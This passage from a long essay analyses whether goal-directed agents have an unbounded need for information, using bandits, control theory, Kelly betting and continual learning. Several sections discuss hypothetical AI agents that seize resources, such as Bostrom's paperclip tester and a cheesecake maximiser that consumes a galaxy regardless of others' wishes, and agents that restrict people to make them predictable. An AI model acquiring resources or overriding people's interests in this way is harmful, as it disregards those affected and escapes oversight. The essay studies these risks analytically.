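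So the player never stops exploring, but it learns very little from the later trials. The typical error in an estimated success rate is proportional to one over the square root of the number of trials, so each further bit of precision requires four times as many trials. Between round one million and round one trillion, the number of trials of the inferior arm doubles, and the extra 677 trials provide about half a bit of information about its success rate.

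### What long plans require

A bandit player needs to know only which arm is best. Most agents also have to know where their actions lead, because a plan with many steps depends on the result of each step. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an agent must know about its world if it can carry out a wide range of such plans.

They assume a world with a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can eventually reach from any other. The agent has at least two actions and always sees which situation it is in. The probability that a given action leads from one situation to another is fixed. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. In one of their examples, a robot must either repair a machine, by performing a series of steps correctly, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's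 depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

Under these assumptions, someone who could see what the agent would do for each goal could work out every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it attempts. For instance, suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent could choose between making the door open more than 60 times in 100 presses and making it open at most 60 times. A competent agent will choose the more likely result, which shows whether the probability is above or below roughly 0.6. Repeating the choice with other numbers narrows down the probability. If the agent's choices reveal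 the probability this precisely, the agent must have learned it, in some form, at least this precisely.

For an agent with no failures and a true probability of 0.5, the possible error falls from about 7 percentage points at depth 100 to 0.7 points at depth 10,000. This tenfold narrowing takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits for each transition probability. A world with ten situations and four actions has 360 transition probabilities, so the deeper goals require nearly 1,200 more bits in total. The best policy for a single fixed reward contains only 20 bits, so an agent that can pursue many long goals must know far more than one that always pursues the same goal.

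A high failure rate relaxes the requirement only slightly. An agent that succeeds half as often as possible could have an error about 1.4 times as large as one that succeeds as often as possible, and deeper goals would still force that error towards zero. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the possible error at depth 100 is more than four times that probability, so the agent may not have learned that the transition can happen at all. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its very next action even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

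They also tested the result on agents that did not meet one of its conditions. They generated a random world with 20 situations and five actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. But the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth of goals the agents could handle.

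The theorem is about what a competent agent must have learned, not what it would seek to learn. Training may have provided the knowledge before the agent had any goals, and an agent with a single modest goal doesn't need this general competence. But the theorem does give an agent that wants to carry out longer and longer plans a reason to keep learning, even in a fixed world, because the precision it needs never stops rising as its plans get longer. If it learns by watching what happens, it needs about a hundred times as many observations to reduce its error to a tenth of what it was.

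### A limit from the agent's starting beliefs

Each transition probability could in principle be any number between 0 and 1, so there is always another decimal place to learn. But the amount left to learn is finite if the agent starts with a finite set of possible worlds. For example, if it thinks its world is one of a thousand equally likely candidates, its uncertainty about which one has an entropy of just under ten bits. It cannot expect to gain more information than that about its world, however long it investigates.

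An agent gains information by reducing the entropy of its beliefs. If that entropy is H₀ at the start and Hₙ after n observations, the total expected gain is H₀ minus the expected value of Hₙ. Since entropy cannot be negative, the total expected gain is at most H₀.

An infinite list of candidates can have finite entropy if the agent gives most of its probability to a few of them. If it gives the first candidate a probability of one half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the entropy is only two bits. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses beliefs of this kind about every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The agent gives less probability to worlds that need longer programs, and the probabilities fall just fast enough for the entropy to be finite.

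*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent whose only goal is to learn as much as possible about its world. Even this agent cannot expect to gain more information than the entropy of its starting beliefs. A less careful definition of information would remove that limit. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Orseau explained that an earlier version of the agent could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Each flicker on the screen is unpredictable, but once the agent knows that the pattern is random, it learns nothing more about the laws of its world by watching. The 2013 design ignores such noise.

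The limit on total information also affects how often an agent explores. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Inq, which sometimes sets aside its best current plan and acts to gain information instead. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. Since the total information it can expect to gain is finite, its probability of exploring approaches zero, but it may never stop exploring. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t will explore only about 14 times on average in the first million rounds, but it will continue to explore occasionally, without end.

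Inq's performance eventually approaches the best possible in any of the worlds it considers, provided that its planning horizon does not keep growing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an ever-growing horizon could achieve this, because the horizon might grow faster than the agent could learn about the distant future. Goal depth has a similar effect in the work of Richens and colleagues. In both cases, looking further ahead can increase the need for information even though the laws of the world stay the same.

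The entropy limit has two weaknesses. First, it is an expectation based on the agent's starting beliefs, so an agent that thought its actual world very unlikely may have much more to learn than it expected. Second, it covers only the hypotheses the agent considered at the start. A physical machine can hold only finitely many hypotheses at once, so the entropy of its beliefs about them is always finite. But if it later thinks of a hypothesis it had left out, the original limit no longer applies.

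### When looking is dangerous

So far, a bad trial has only slightly reduced the agent's income. Richens and colleagues' theorem even assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Much of the theory of learning agents makes a similar assumption, although real agents can make mistakes that destroy them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They studied agents that are certain to become optimal in every computable world, meaning that their expected future reward approaches the best still possible from wherever they are. They added the assumption, which they call "No Heaven", that the actual world never offers a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever.

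They first prove that such an agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose the agent has jumped off a particular wall ten times and would never do so again. Some computable world matches all of its experience so far but gives it maximum reward forever after the eleventh jump. The agent would never become optimal in that world, so an agent that is certain to become optimal in every world has to jump again. The same reasoning applies after the eleventh jump, and to any other plan that the agent repeatedly gets a chance to carry out.

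If a plan has even a small chance of destroying the agent, repeating it forever is fatal. With a 1% risk each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The only other possibility is that eventually nothing the agent could do would have any appreciable chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call this state incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it lost the ability to destroy itself. They point out that even a pen can give a person this ability, as staff in mental hospitals know. They conclude that the agent will, with certainty, be either destroyed or incapacitated.

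The result depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable world, however contrived. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns very little probability to worlds where the eleventh jump brings bliss, so it does not jump. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent that wants to survive will leave some questions like this unanswered.

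Such an agent may stop exploring even when nothing threatens it. In another of the paper's examples, one action always yields half a point, while another yields nothing until an unknown date and a full point in every round after that. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date will never come, and it values each round 10% less than the one before. At the start, the uncertain action is worth trying because there is a one in four chance that it already yields a point. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the agent becomes 99% confident that the date will never come, and no later attempt is worth the lost half point. The possibility of destruction would only strengthen the case for stopping.

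Danger is less of a reason to avoid learning when an agent can learn safely. An agent can inspect a cliff without jumping off it, and the more dangerous the cliff, the more useful the inspection. Even the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids traps it could never leave. Cohen and colleagues propose another safe method, where an agent called Mentee explores by letting a mentor act for it. Mentee asks for help less and less often, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

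Mentee was tested in a simulated ten-by-ten grid in which some squares gave rewards and others were permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor move in about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two other agents that explored by themselves, all of which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

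### Whether the drive is bounded in a fixed world

The rate at which an agent needs information has a limit in all of these models, and it usually falls towards zero. An agent that discounts the future eventually stops experimenting, while one that does not may continue for ever, but with longer and longer gaps between experiments.

The total amount of information is bounded for the discounting agent, and for any agent whose starting beliefs have finite entropy. If neither condition holds, the total can grow forever, though in the bandit problem learning another half a bit about an inferior arm is justified only when there are a million times as many rounds.

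The value of the information is also bounded if the agent discounts the future, as in the two-machine example, where it could never exceed £5. Without discounting, a better machine brings another 10p every round, so the value has no limit, as with the baker's oven.

The resources an agent uses to learn are bounded if it eventually stops experimenting. The reward that Lai and Robbins's player gives up by experimenting grows without limit, but it is an ever smaller share of the player's total reward. An agent that makes longer and longer plans could need far more resources to learn, because each further bit of precision about its world takes four times as many observations as the last.

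## Information that goes out of date

In a world with fixed laws, an agent needs new information less and less often, because what it has learned stays true. But when an agent has to track something that moves, what it has learned goes out of date. For example, a captain must keep a ship near the centre line of a channel in thick fog. The current doubles the ship's distance from the line every minute unless he corrects it. He can't see the line, so he depends on radio reports from a lookout on shore.

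### The least an agent needs to stay in control

Suppose the captain knows only that the ship is somewhere in a strip two metres wide, centred on the line. A minute later the strip has doubled to four metres. A one-bit report each minute, "left half" or "right half", exactly cancels this doubling by narrowing the strip to two metres again, and the captain then steers to centre it on the line.

But a choice between two reports leaves no spare capacity for surprises. If gusts of wind move the ship by up to 10 cm either way each minute, the strip widens by 10 cm a minute indefinitely. If the lookout can send one of three reports instead, which takes 1.58 bits, the strip settles at a width of 20 cm.

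In general, suppose an error multiplies by a at each step. A report of R bits can distinguish at most 2ᴿ cases, so it can divide the captain's uncertainty by at most 2ᴿ. To keep control in the presence of any disturbance, he needs

R > log₂ a.

This is the data-rate theorem. For a = 2, the agent needs more than 1 bit per step. For a = 1.1, it needs more than 0.14 bits, so a yes-or-no report every seven steps can be enough, but one every eight steps cannot. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits various control theorists with the formula for systems without noise, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, among others, with more general versions. Girish Nair and Robin Evans extended the theorem in 2004 to random disturbances and noisy measurements. For an agent that controls several independent quantities, the requirement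 is the sum of log₂ a over those with a greater than 1, because quantities whose errors shrink by themselves need no bits.

The captain can't avoid the requirement by learning a lot at the start. Even if he knew the ship's position to the nearest millimetre, his uncertainty would grow to about a kilometre in twenty minutes. Each extra bit of initial precision delays this by one minute. So he needs information at a bounded rate, but the total he needs grows without limit. A million minutes of control require at least a million bits.

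The theorem gives a minimum rate of information, but the captain may want more. In the windy channel, four possible reports would keep the ship within a strip 10 cm wide, and ten would keep it within 2.5 cm. Each further bit roughly halves the width, so more information always allows some improvement. But if each bit takes effort to obtain and being slightly off the line does only a little harm, he will settle on a finite rate.

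Lasting knowledge can reduce the need for information that goes out of date. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that when a controller knows the system's parameters only roughly, the data rate it needs depends on that uncertainty as well as on the system's instability. A captain who studied the current once could therefore manage with fewer reports afterwards. Unreliable reports increase the need for information. Under the conditions in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, the chance that a mistake about an old report is still uncorrected must fall quickly with the report's age, because the effect of the mistake grows by a factor of *a* at every step.

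### What a tip is worth to a bettor

The captain needs information just to stay where he is. An agent that reinvests its gains can use information to grow, and in 1956 J. L. Kelly worked out how fast.

Suppose a bettor can bet on a fair coin at even odds, round after round, and receives a tip before each toss that is right 80% of the time. If she stakes everything, the first wrong tip ruins her, and she has only an 11% chance of surviving ten rounds. Kelly's rule is to stake the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, here 60% of her wealth. A correct tip then multiplies her wealth by 1.6 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.4. Over many rounds, her growth rate is

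0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 = 0.278 bits per round,

which means that her wealth grows by about 21% a round. With a perfect tip she could safely stake everything, and would double her wealth each time, which is a growth rate of 1 bit.

Those figures are also the mutual information between the tip and the coin, and the match is not a coincidence. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x, y the tip, and o(x) the amount a bookmaker returns for each pound staked on x. The bettor divides all her wealth among the outcomes, putting a share b(x | y) on each. (Staking 60% and keeping 40% has the same effect as putting 80% on one side of the coin and 20% on the other.) Her growth rate is

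G = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [b(x | y) o(x)].

Her best division is to match the probabilities, b(x | y) = p(x | y), because any other lowers G by the divergence between the two, which is never negative. Without a tip, the best she can do is b(x) = p(x). When one subtracts the second growth rate from the first, the odds cancel:

ΔG = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)] = I(X; Y).

A tip can raise the growth rate of a bettor's wealth by at most the entropy of the outcome, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 3 bits for a race between eight equally matched horses. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes that a tip unrelated to the outcome adds nothing, and that a bettor who follows the rule can lose money on any one race but never all of their money.

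A second tip of the same quality, with independent errors, would add another 0.18 bits and raise her growth to about 38% a round. She can use it because she can vary her stake, whereas a second reading was worthless to the agent choosing between two boxes. Small amounts of information are more likely to be useful to agents that can make small adjustments.

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) derives the same formula for biological populations, with numbers of organisms in place of the gambler's money and signals from the environment in place of tips.

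Real bettors do not sustain Kelly's growth rate for long. According to *KellyBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long sequences of bets, the professional gambler Bill Benter staked less than Kelly's formula recommends because his probabilities were estimates. He limited his bets further because large ones moved the odds against him. Nobody can win more than other people are prepared to stake, so wealth eventually stops compounding and each tip is worth a roughly fixed sum.

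The bettor also has to know how good her tips are, and that knowledge can go out of date. Suppose the tips are now 80% accurate but she relies on an old estimate:

| Accuracy she believes in | Share of wealth she stakes | Growth rate (bits per round) | Change in wealth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.146 | +11% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.278 | +21% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.214 | +16% |
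| 95% | 90% | 0.076 | +5% |
| 99% | 98% | −0.340 | −21% |

If her source used to be right 99% of the time and she hasn't noticed the decline, she loses a fifth of her wealth each round and would do better to ignore the tips, even though they still contain information. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns the value of information calculated from the agent's own probabilities, because hers are wrong. So an agent that stops checking its information as the world changes may do worse than an agent that never had that information.

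### Extending Kelly's result to other goals

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, applies this mathematics to any goal-directed agent. In place of money, the agent has some resource, such as energy, computing power or attention, that it turns into progress towards its goal. Qian assumes that progress in one round becomes resources for the next. The same derivation then shows that the extra growth an agent can get from observing the world is at most the mutual information between its observations and the world. Qian credits the mathematics to Kelly and to a 1988 paper by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover. The claim that other goals behave like reinvested money is therefore the part that needs assessing.

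Qian's conclusion that an agent cannot create value faster than it can perceive the world is too strong. A bettor who already knows that a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time, and who can still get even odds, will grow 21% richer each round without receiving another bit. The theorem limits only what new observations add, and it concerns the logarithm of wealth. If the bettor with 80% tips cared only about her expected wealth in pounds, she would stake everything every time, and her expected wealth would rise by 60% a round. Starting with £10, she would have an 11% chance of holding £10,240 after ten rounds and an 89% chance of holding nothing, which gives an expected £1,100. This is the best plan for an agent whose utility is the number of pounds it ends up with, though most people would call it a bad one.

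The theory depends heavily on the assumption of compounding. If the bettor instead stakes £10 a day and spends whatever she wins, an 80% tip is worth £6 a day to her and a perfect one £10, so the 80% tip's 0.278 bits give her more than half the benefit of a full bit. Both sums would change with the stake. Information still has value every day, but a bit no longer has a fixed value, and nothing grows exponentially. Qian accepts that the theory doesn't cover goals an agent can fully satisfy, all-or-nothing goals or a taste for risk. It starts from agents that always have a use for more resources, so it can't show that agents in general have an endless use for information.

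Qian also tested the theory on small language models, with between half a billion and eight billion parameters, on tasks that included classifying texts, answering mathematical questions and writing code. Qian used some of each model's answers to estimate how far to trust it, then calculated how fast a bettor's wealth would have grown on the remaining answers using those estimates; the models themselves placed no bets. Over 42 combinations of model and task, the calculated growth rose by about 0.95 units for each unit of mutual information between the models' answers and the correct ones. As Qian says, the two quantities are equal by definition when calculated from the same answers. A slope near one on new answers seems to show mainly that each model made similar mistakes in both sets. Nobody has independently replicated the result.

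### Agents much smaller than their world

The captain and the bettor have no trouble remembering what matters, but most agents cannot store everything that might be useful. Those agents can keep getting new information forever, even from an unchanging world.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on systems that learn from reward, set out this idea in 2024 as the "big world hypothesis". Javed had presented it the year before in a talk at the University of Alberta. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a summary on the website of the Canadian research institute Amii, describes a world several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to behave and has to work with approximations. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that an agent must update these approximations continuously. They have since founded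 a company to build agents that do so, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

An agent with limited memory may have to keep learning even in a world that never changes. Suppose a traveller lives in an unchanging country of a thousand towns, where a map of each town takes 100 bits and her notebook holds ten maps. If she always moves on to a neighbouring town, she has to keep erasing maps of places she has left to make room for maps of places nearby. The whole country contains only 100,000 bits, but over a long life she will take in far more than that, because she keeps relearning the same towns. The entropy limit on learning in a fixed world counts each fact once, so it assumes an agent that does not forget. Her rate of learning is still limited, since she can never use more new information at a time than the notebook holds.

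Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, put this in mathematical form. They measure an agent's capacity by the mutual information between its memory and everything it has observed. A world is "non-stationary" for that agent if new observations keep providing information about the future that its memory lacks, even if the world's laws are fixed. They prove that the agent's excess prediction error is the sum of a loss from forgetting, when it discards information that would still have been useful, and a loss from "implasticity", when it fails to take in useful information from the latest observation. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had made a similar division. An agent that stops learning forgets nothing more, but its implasticity loss continues if the world is non-stationary for it.

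Their example of such a world is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells. The same fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule takes only eight bits to write down, but the agent sees only part of a very long row, and cells it has never seen keep affecting those it can see.

Kumar and colleagues admit an exception. If the traveller's next trip is equally likely to be to any town in the country, ten old maps are as useful as ten new ones, and she has no reason to keep redrawing them. They reply that such worlds do not reflect reality. That may be so, but the requirement that the best agent of limited capacity should never stop learning is one of the standards their paper proposes for test environments, not a finding about the world.

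The benefit of a larger memory also depends on the world. Kumar and colleagues want environments where, for example, ten times the capacity always cuts the error to a tenth. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, solved a simpler case in which memory runs out of uses much sooner. Their agent tracks a quantity that tends to fade towards zero while random shocks keep moving it. It sees the quantity only through noisy readings, and can retain at most B bits from them. In the long run, its average squared error is

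M + 4⁻ᴮ (Σ − M),

where Σ is the error of an agent that retains nothing and M is that of an agent with unlimited memory. If 95% of the quantity carries over from one step to the next, and the shocks and the reading errors both have a variance of 1, the error is 10.3 with no memory, 3.0 with one bit, 1.2 with two and 0.76 with three. It can never fall below 0.61.

Yet even an agent with unlimited memory has to keep taking readings to stay accurate in this world. Each reading removes about two-thirds of a bit of uncertainty, and if the readings stopped, the error would climb back to 10.3 but no higher. Unlike the captain, who loses his ship if he stops listening, this agent would lose only a fixed amount of accuracy. If the resources needed for readings are worth more than that accuracy, the agent should not take readings.

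When memory is scarce, the formula favours information that lasts. Wen and colleagues consider an agent that tracks many quantities at once. Some keep 99% of their value from one step to the next, some 95% and some 90%. The agent should retain nothing about the 95% group until it has about 1.2 bits on each quantity in the 99% group, and nothing about the 90% group until that figure reaches about 1.7 bits.

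Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that even a sufficiently large agent could not escape these limits, because any real agent is part of its world and so has less capacity than the whole. This seems right. They also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only for agents whose goal is to maximise "interactivity", which is roughly the amount of complex behaviour an agent produces that it can predict only by continuing to learn. In practice, they measure it by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, so the theorem follows almost directly from the goal. In their experiment, the agents observed only their own actions. The successful ones produced a slowly changing wave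 of actions, which gave them something new to predict without any outside world.

Such agents resemble one that values discovery for its own sake, and they are weak evidence about agents that want information only as a means. For the latter, the size of the world matters only if the unknown parts affect the goal. A thermostat is far smaller than the world, but the only information it needs is whether the room is too cold.

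### Rivals who adapt

A rival may change her behaviour in response to what others learn about her, whereas a current doesn't change when the captain learns about it. Suppose one player hides a coin under her hand and another guesses which side is up, for £1 a round. If the hider chooses heads 60% of the time and the guesser notices, he can always say heads and win an average of 20p a round. Once the hider sees this, she can switch to choosing tails 60% of the time, and if he keeps saying heads, he loses an average of 20p a round. He then has to study her again, and once he succeeds, she has a reason to change again.

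This chase can end if the hider picks a side at random each time, with equal chances, because she then has no habits to discover and her past choices are worth nothing to the guesser. But a mirror that showed him the coin would still be worth £1 a round, and would give him one bit a round until she noticed it. Rivalry can therefore make one kind of information worthless without reducing the value of another. It also gives the hider a new reason to seek information, because she needs to find out whether there is a mirror.

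A rival can keep an agent from learning her habits by changing them quickly, even if her choices aren't perfectly random. If the guesser knows that the hider favours one side by 60 to 40, but not which side, a single round gives him about 0.03 bits about which it is. He would need dozens of rounds to be fairly sure, so if she changes her preference every five or ten, he will rarely find out in time to use it. A changing world gives an agent more to learn only while the agent can learn faster than its knowledge goes out of date.

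Rivals also change how much information is enough. Kelly's bettor faced fixed odds, so other people's tips did her no harm. In a betting pool, where the winners divide the losers' stakes, the odds depend on what everyone bets. Since all the bettors face the same odds, the difference between two bettors' growth rates equals the difference in how much information they have. If both have one 80% tip per round, neither gains on the other. If one of them buys a second tip, her wealth relative to her rival's grows by about 13% a round. The rival then has a reason to buy a second tip too, which removes her advantage and leaves both paying more. This can continue until each has one bit of information per round, enough to know the result of every toss in advance.

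Qian ran markets of this kind with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic. The gap in growth matched the gap in information to within 0.07 bits, and in four out of five comparisons in a live market, the better-informed agents did better. The theory also predicted that identical agents with equal information would stay equally rich, but they did not, because some bet everything and lost it.

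### Making the world easier to predict

So far the agent has taken its surroundings as given, but an agent with enough power could change them. A captain could moor the ship, or build a breakwater to weaken the current. By the data-rate theorem, reducing a from 2 to 1.1 cuts the information he needs by 86%. Below 1, errors shrink by themselves and he needs none. The sea squirt does something similar when it attaches itself to a rock. People do it constantly too. For example, a train driver doesn't have to steer because someone laid rails. If power makes such changes easier, the agents most able to gather information might need it least.

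Simplifying the world often takes more resources than monitoring it. The baker who buys a daily rain forecast for £36.50 a year could put a glass roof over her street so that rain no longer kept customers at home. She would no longer need the forecasts, but the money saved would cover very little of the roof's cost. A better reason to build it is that it would bring in customers on wet days, which a forecast cannot do. An agent would probably change its surroundings mainly to get better results, and needing less information would be a side effect.

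The need for new information would seldom fall to zero, because mooring ropes fray and someone has to check them. If a rope has a one in a thousand chance of failing on any day, a daily inspection provides about 0.011 bits. The drifting ship required at least 1,440 bits a day, so mooring it reduces the rate by a factor of more than 100,000, but the inspections continue for as long as anyone wants to keep the ship.

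Whether the overall rate falls depends on what the agent does next. If it moored one ship and stopped there, it would need almost no information from then on, but if it used its spare time to acquire and moor more ships, it would need as much as before once it had about 130,000. So an agent that keeps expanding can need more information every year even as it makes each part of its world simpler.

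Rivals are harder to make predictable than currents. The hider has every reason to remain unpredictable, and the guesser could change that only by limiting what she can do, for instance by forcing her to show heads every time. An agent that needed little information because it had restricted everyone around it in this way would be no less dangerous than one that watched them constantly. If its goal were to give people what they want, it would still have to find out whenever their wishes changed.

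## What open-ended and limited goals leave to learn

The captain in the fog needs reports for ever because the current keeps moving his ship. Even without such changes, in some circumstances a limited goal makes an agent learn for ever, while an open-ended goal lets it stop. This may seem surprising, because an agent with a limited goal, such as making 32 paperclips, can finish, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can always do better.

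The argument that an open-ended goal creates an unbounded drive for information has three premises:

1. The agent can always achieve its goal to a higher degree.
2. Whatever the agent already knows, some fact it has not yet learned would help it to do so.
3. That help is worth more than the resources the agent needs to learn the fact.

If all of these are true, the agent always has a reason to learn something more. But it may not have to learn quickly, because the useful facts might turn up a century apart, and those facts might not be worth much in total.

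### More of the same

An open-ended goal by definition leaves room for improvement, although physics may eventually prevent any more of it. Bostrom notes that because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, an agent will in the end be unable to reach any region it has not already colonised.

An agent with more to achieve does not always have more to learn, though the argument assumes it does. An agent can make more paperclips by finding a better way to bend wire, but also by bending more wire. Once it has the best method, it can keep making paperclips until the wire runs out, without learning anything new.

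Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, with tastier cheesecake counting for more. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to try them. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to make every plausible kind of cheesecake once, regardless of what anyone else wanted that galaxy for. It would also explore any technology with the slightest chance of helping. Once the expected gains from further exploration became infinitesimal, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real AI to have such a simple goal.

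A galaxy is only a billionth of this agent's supplies, so using one for research is worthwhile if it makes the remaining cheesecakes about a billionth tastier. An agent with more supplies should explore more, but use a smaller share of its supplies to do so. Suppose an agent has the ingredients for N cheesecakes and must decide in advance how many recipes to try. Each new recipe is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of tastiness from 0 to 1. The best of n recipes has an expected score of n/(n + 1), and the agent does best if it tries about √(2N) of them. With ingredients for a million cheesecakes, it should try about 1,400 recipes, which uses one cheesecake in 700. With a hundred times the ingredients, it should try about 14,000, which uses one in 7,000.

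The share of cheesecakes the agent should spend on new recipes depends on how much better the best recipes are than the rest. If tastiness had no upper limit, and each extra point made a recipe about 2.7 times rarer, the agent should spend about 8% of a million cheesecakes on new recipes, and still about 6% of a hundred million. In practice tastiness probably has a limit, because the ingredients of a cheesecake of a given size can be arranged in only a finite number of distinguishable ways.

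The change from exploring to repeating can be gradual. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *In Praise of Boredom* describes a paperclip maximiser that starts by putting a lot of its resources into preparation. It always uses the most efficient method it has found so far, and as the search for better methods yields less, it spends less time thinking and more time making paperclips.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their example that what tastes good stays the same once the agent has learned it, and that the agent's preferences don't already include a penalty for boredom. Even then, the agent would have to find out which of its ovens had broken down. But an agent that wanted only to keep one oven running would also have to find out whether it had broken down, so this need comes from a changing world rather than from the open-ended goal.

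An open-ended goal can leave an agent with little to learn about how to achieve it, but that little can still be very valuable. For example, a recipe that is 1% tastier improves every later meal by 1%. If the supplies never ran out, that one discovery would have unlimited total value.

### When learning is part of the goal

If the agent instead enjoyed each recipe only once, it would need a new one for every meal and would keep looking until there were no more to find. Yudkowsky argues that humans similarly want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, but that an experience counts as novel only if it teaches them something, which replaying a video game level with the pixels a slightly different shade does not do.

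However, an agent that dislikes repetition doesn't always have to keep learning. One reader of the essay pointed out that people regain interest over time in things they have tired of, so strawberries every six months may not keep getting duller. If the agent's appetite for a recipe recovered fully after a thousand other meals, it could cycle through 1,001 recipes without ever needing another. This wouldn't work only if the agent wanted things it had never encountered before.

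Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent without a preference for novelty would have no reason to acquire one. They compare it to an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes and could change itself to want happiness as well. The AI could correctly foresee that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but also that it would make fewer cubes, so it would leave itself as it was.

The only goal of Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent is to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such agents can explore all the time because they never have to balance exploring against using what they know.

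In a fixed world, a knowledge-seeking agent's goal is limited because its starting beliefs have finite entropy. Once it has learned the world's laws, all its actions are equally good. The earlier version of the agent has no such limit and could watch a detuned television forever, because the noise never runs out. Whether a goal of learning is open-ended therefore depends on what counts as learning.

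### Thirty-two paperclips

In a footnote, Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that an agent with a limited goal would stop once it had achieved it. Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility has the sole goal of making 32 paperclips, and has just made them. It could use extra resources to check the number and specification of the paperclips and correct any mistake, then run more and more tests to be surer. The benefits would fall steeply, but the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources to test with, as long as this had no relevant downside and no other action had a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's later book, uses a version with ten paperclips as an example of an AI turning most resources into infrastructure in pursuit of an apparently self-limiting goal.

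Suppose the agent values success at £100 and failure at nothing, and is 99% confident that its batch is sound. Each inspection detects a faulty batch 90% of the time, independently of the others, and never flags a sound one. The agent can repair any fault it finds. The first inspection is worth 90p, because there is a 0.9% chance that it will find a fault and save the £100. The second is worth 9p, the third 0.9p, and so on. All the inspections together are worth at most £1, the value of perfect information. After ten clean inspections, the chance of a fault is about one in a trillion, but an eleventh inspection would still have some positive value.

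The agent never becomes certain, because a faulty batch could pass any number of these inspections. Better equipment would make this less likely but not impossible, since cameras, scales and memories can all be wrong.

The agent's uncertainty about whether it has succeeded is only 0.08 bits, so it can't learn more than that about its success, however many inspections it carries out. The value of that information is also bounded. But the agent could use any amount of energy to take the photographs and measurements from which it extracts those 0.08 bits, and any amount of storage to keep them.

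### Tests that would change nothing

A test has value only if some result would lead the agent to act differently. In the example, every bad result was a reason to act, because the inspections never gave false alarms. With less reliable tests, the agent could reach a point where it would dismiss a bad result as a mistake, and then it would have no reason to run the test.

Suppose each test is right 90% of the time, whether the batch is sound or faulty. The only remedy is to replace the batch, and any new batch has a 90% chance of being sound. After two good results, the agent is 99.9% confident that its batch is sound. A bad result on the third test would lower that to 98.8%, still above the 90% chance for a new one. The agent would keep the batch whatever the third test showed, so the test is worth nothing by itself, like the second reading of the metal detector.

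But three tests together have value. If all three gave bad results, the agent's confidence would fall to 50%, and it would do better to replace the batch. The chance of this is about one in 500, and replacing the batch would then raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so the three tests are worth about 8p. After ten good results, it would take eleven bad ones in a row to make the agent replace the batch. All the further tests it could run would together be worth more than zero but less than three billionths of a pound.

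This is part of a more general pattern. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that if no result from one source would change an agent's choice, consulting that source can't make another source less valuable, and may make it more valuable. In one example, an agent has chosen the action that suits the most likely of three possible states. One source gives evidence about whether the first state is the true one, but no result from it would change the agent's choice. A second source helps to identify the second state. It is worth 0.068 points on its own and 0.085 points, a quarter more, once the agent has consulted the first source. This is because the first source usually makes the first state less likely, so the main remaining question is whether the second state is the true one, which the second source helps to answer.

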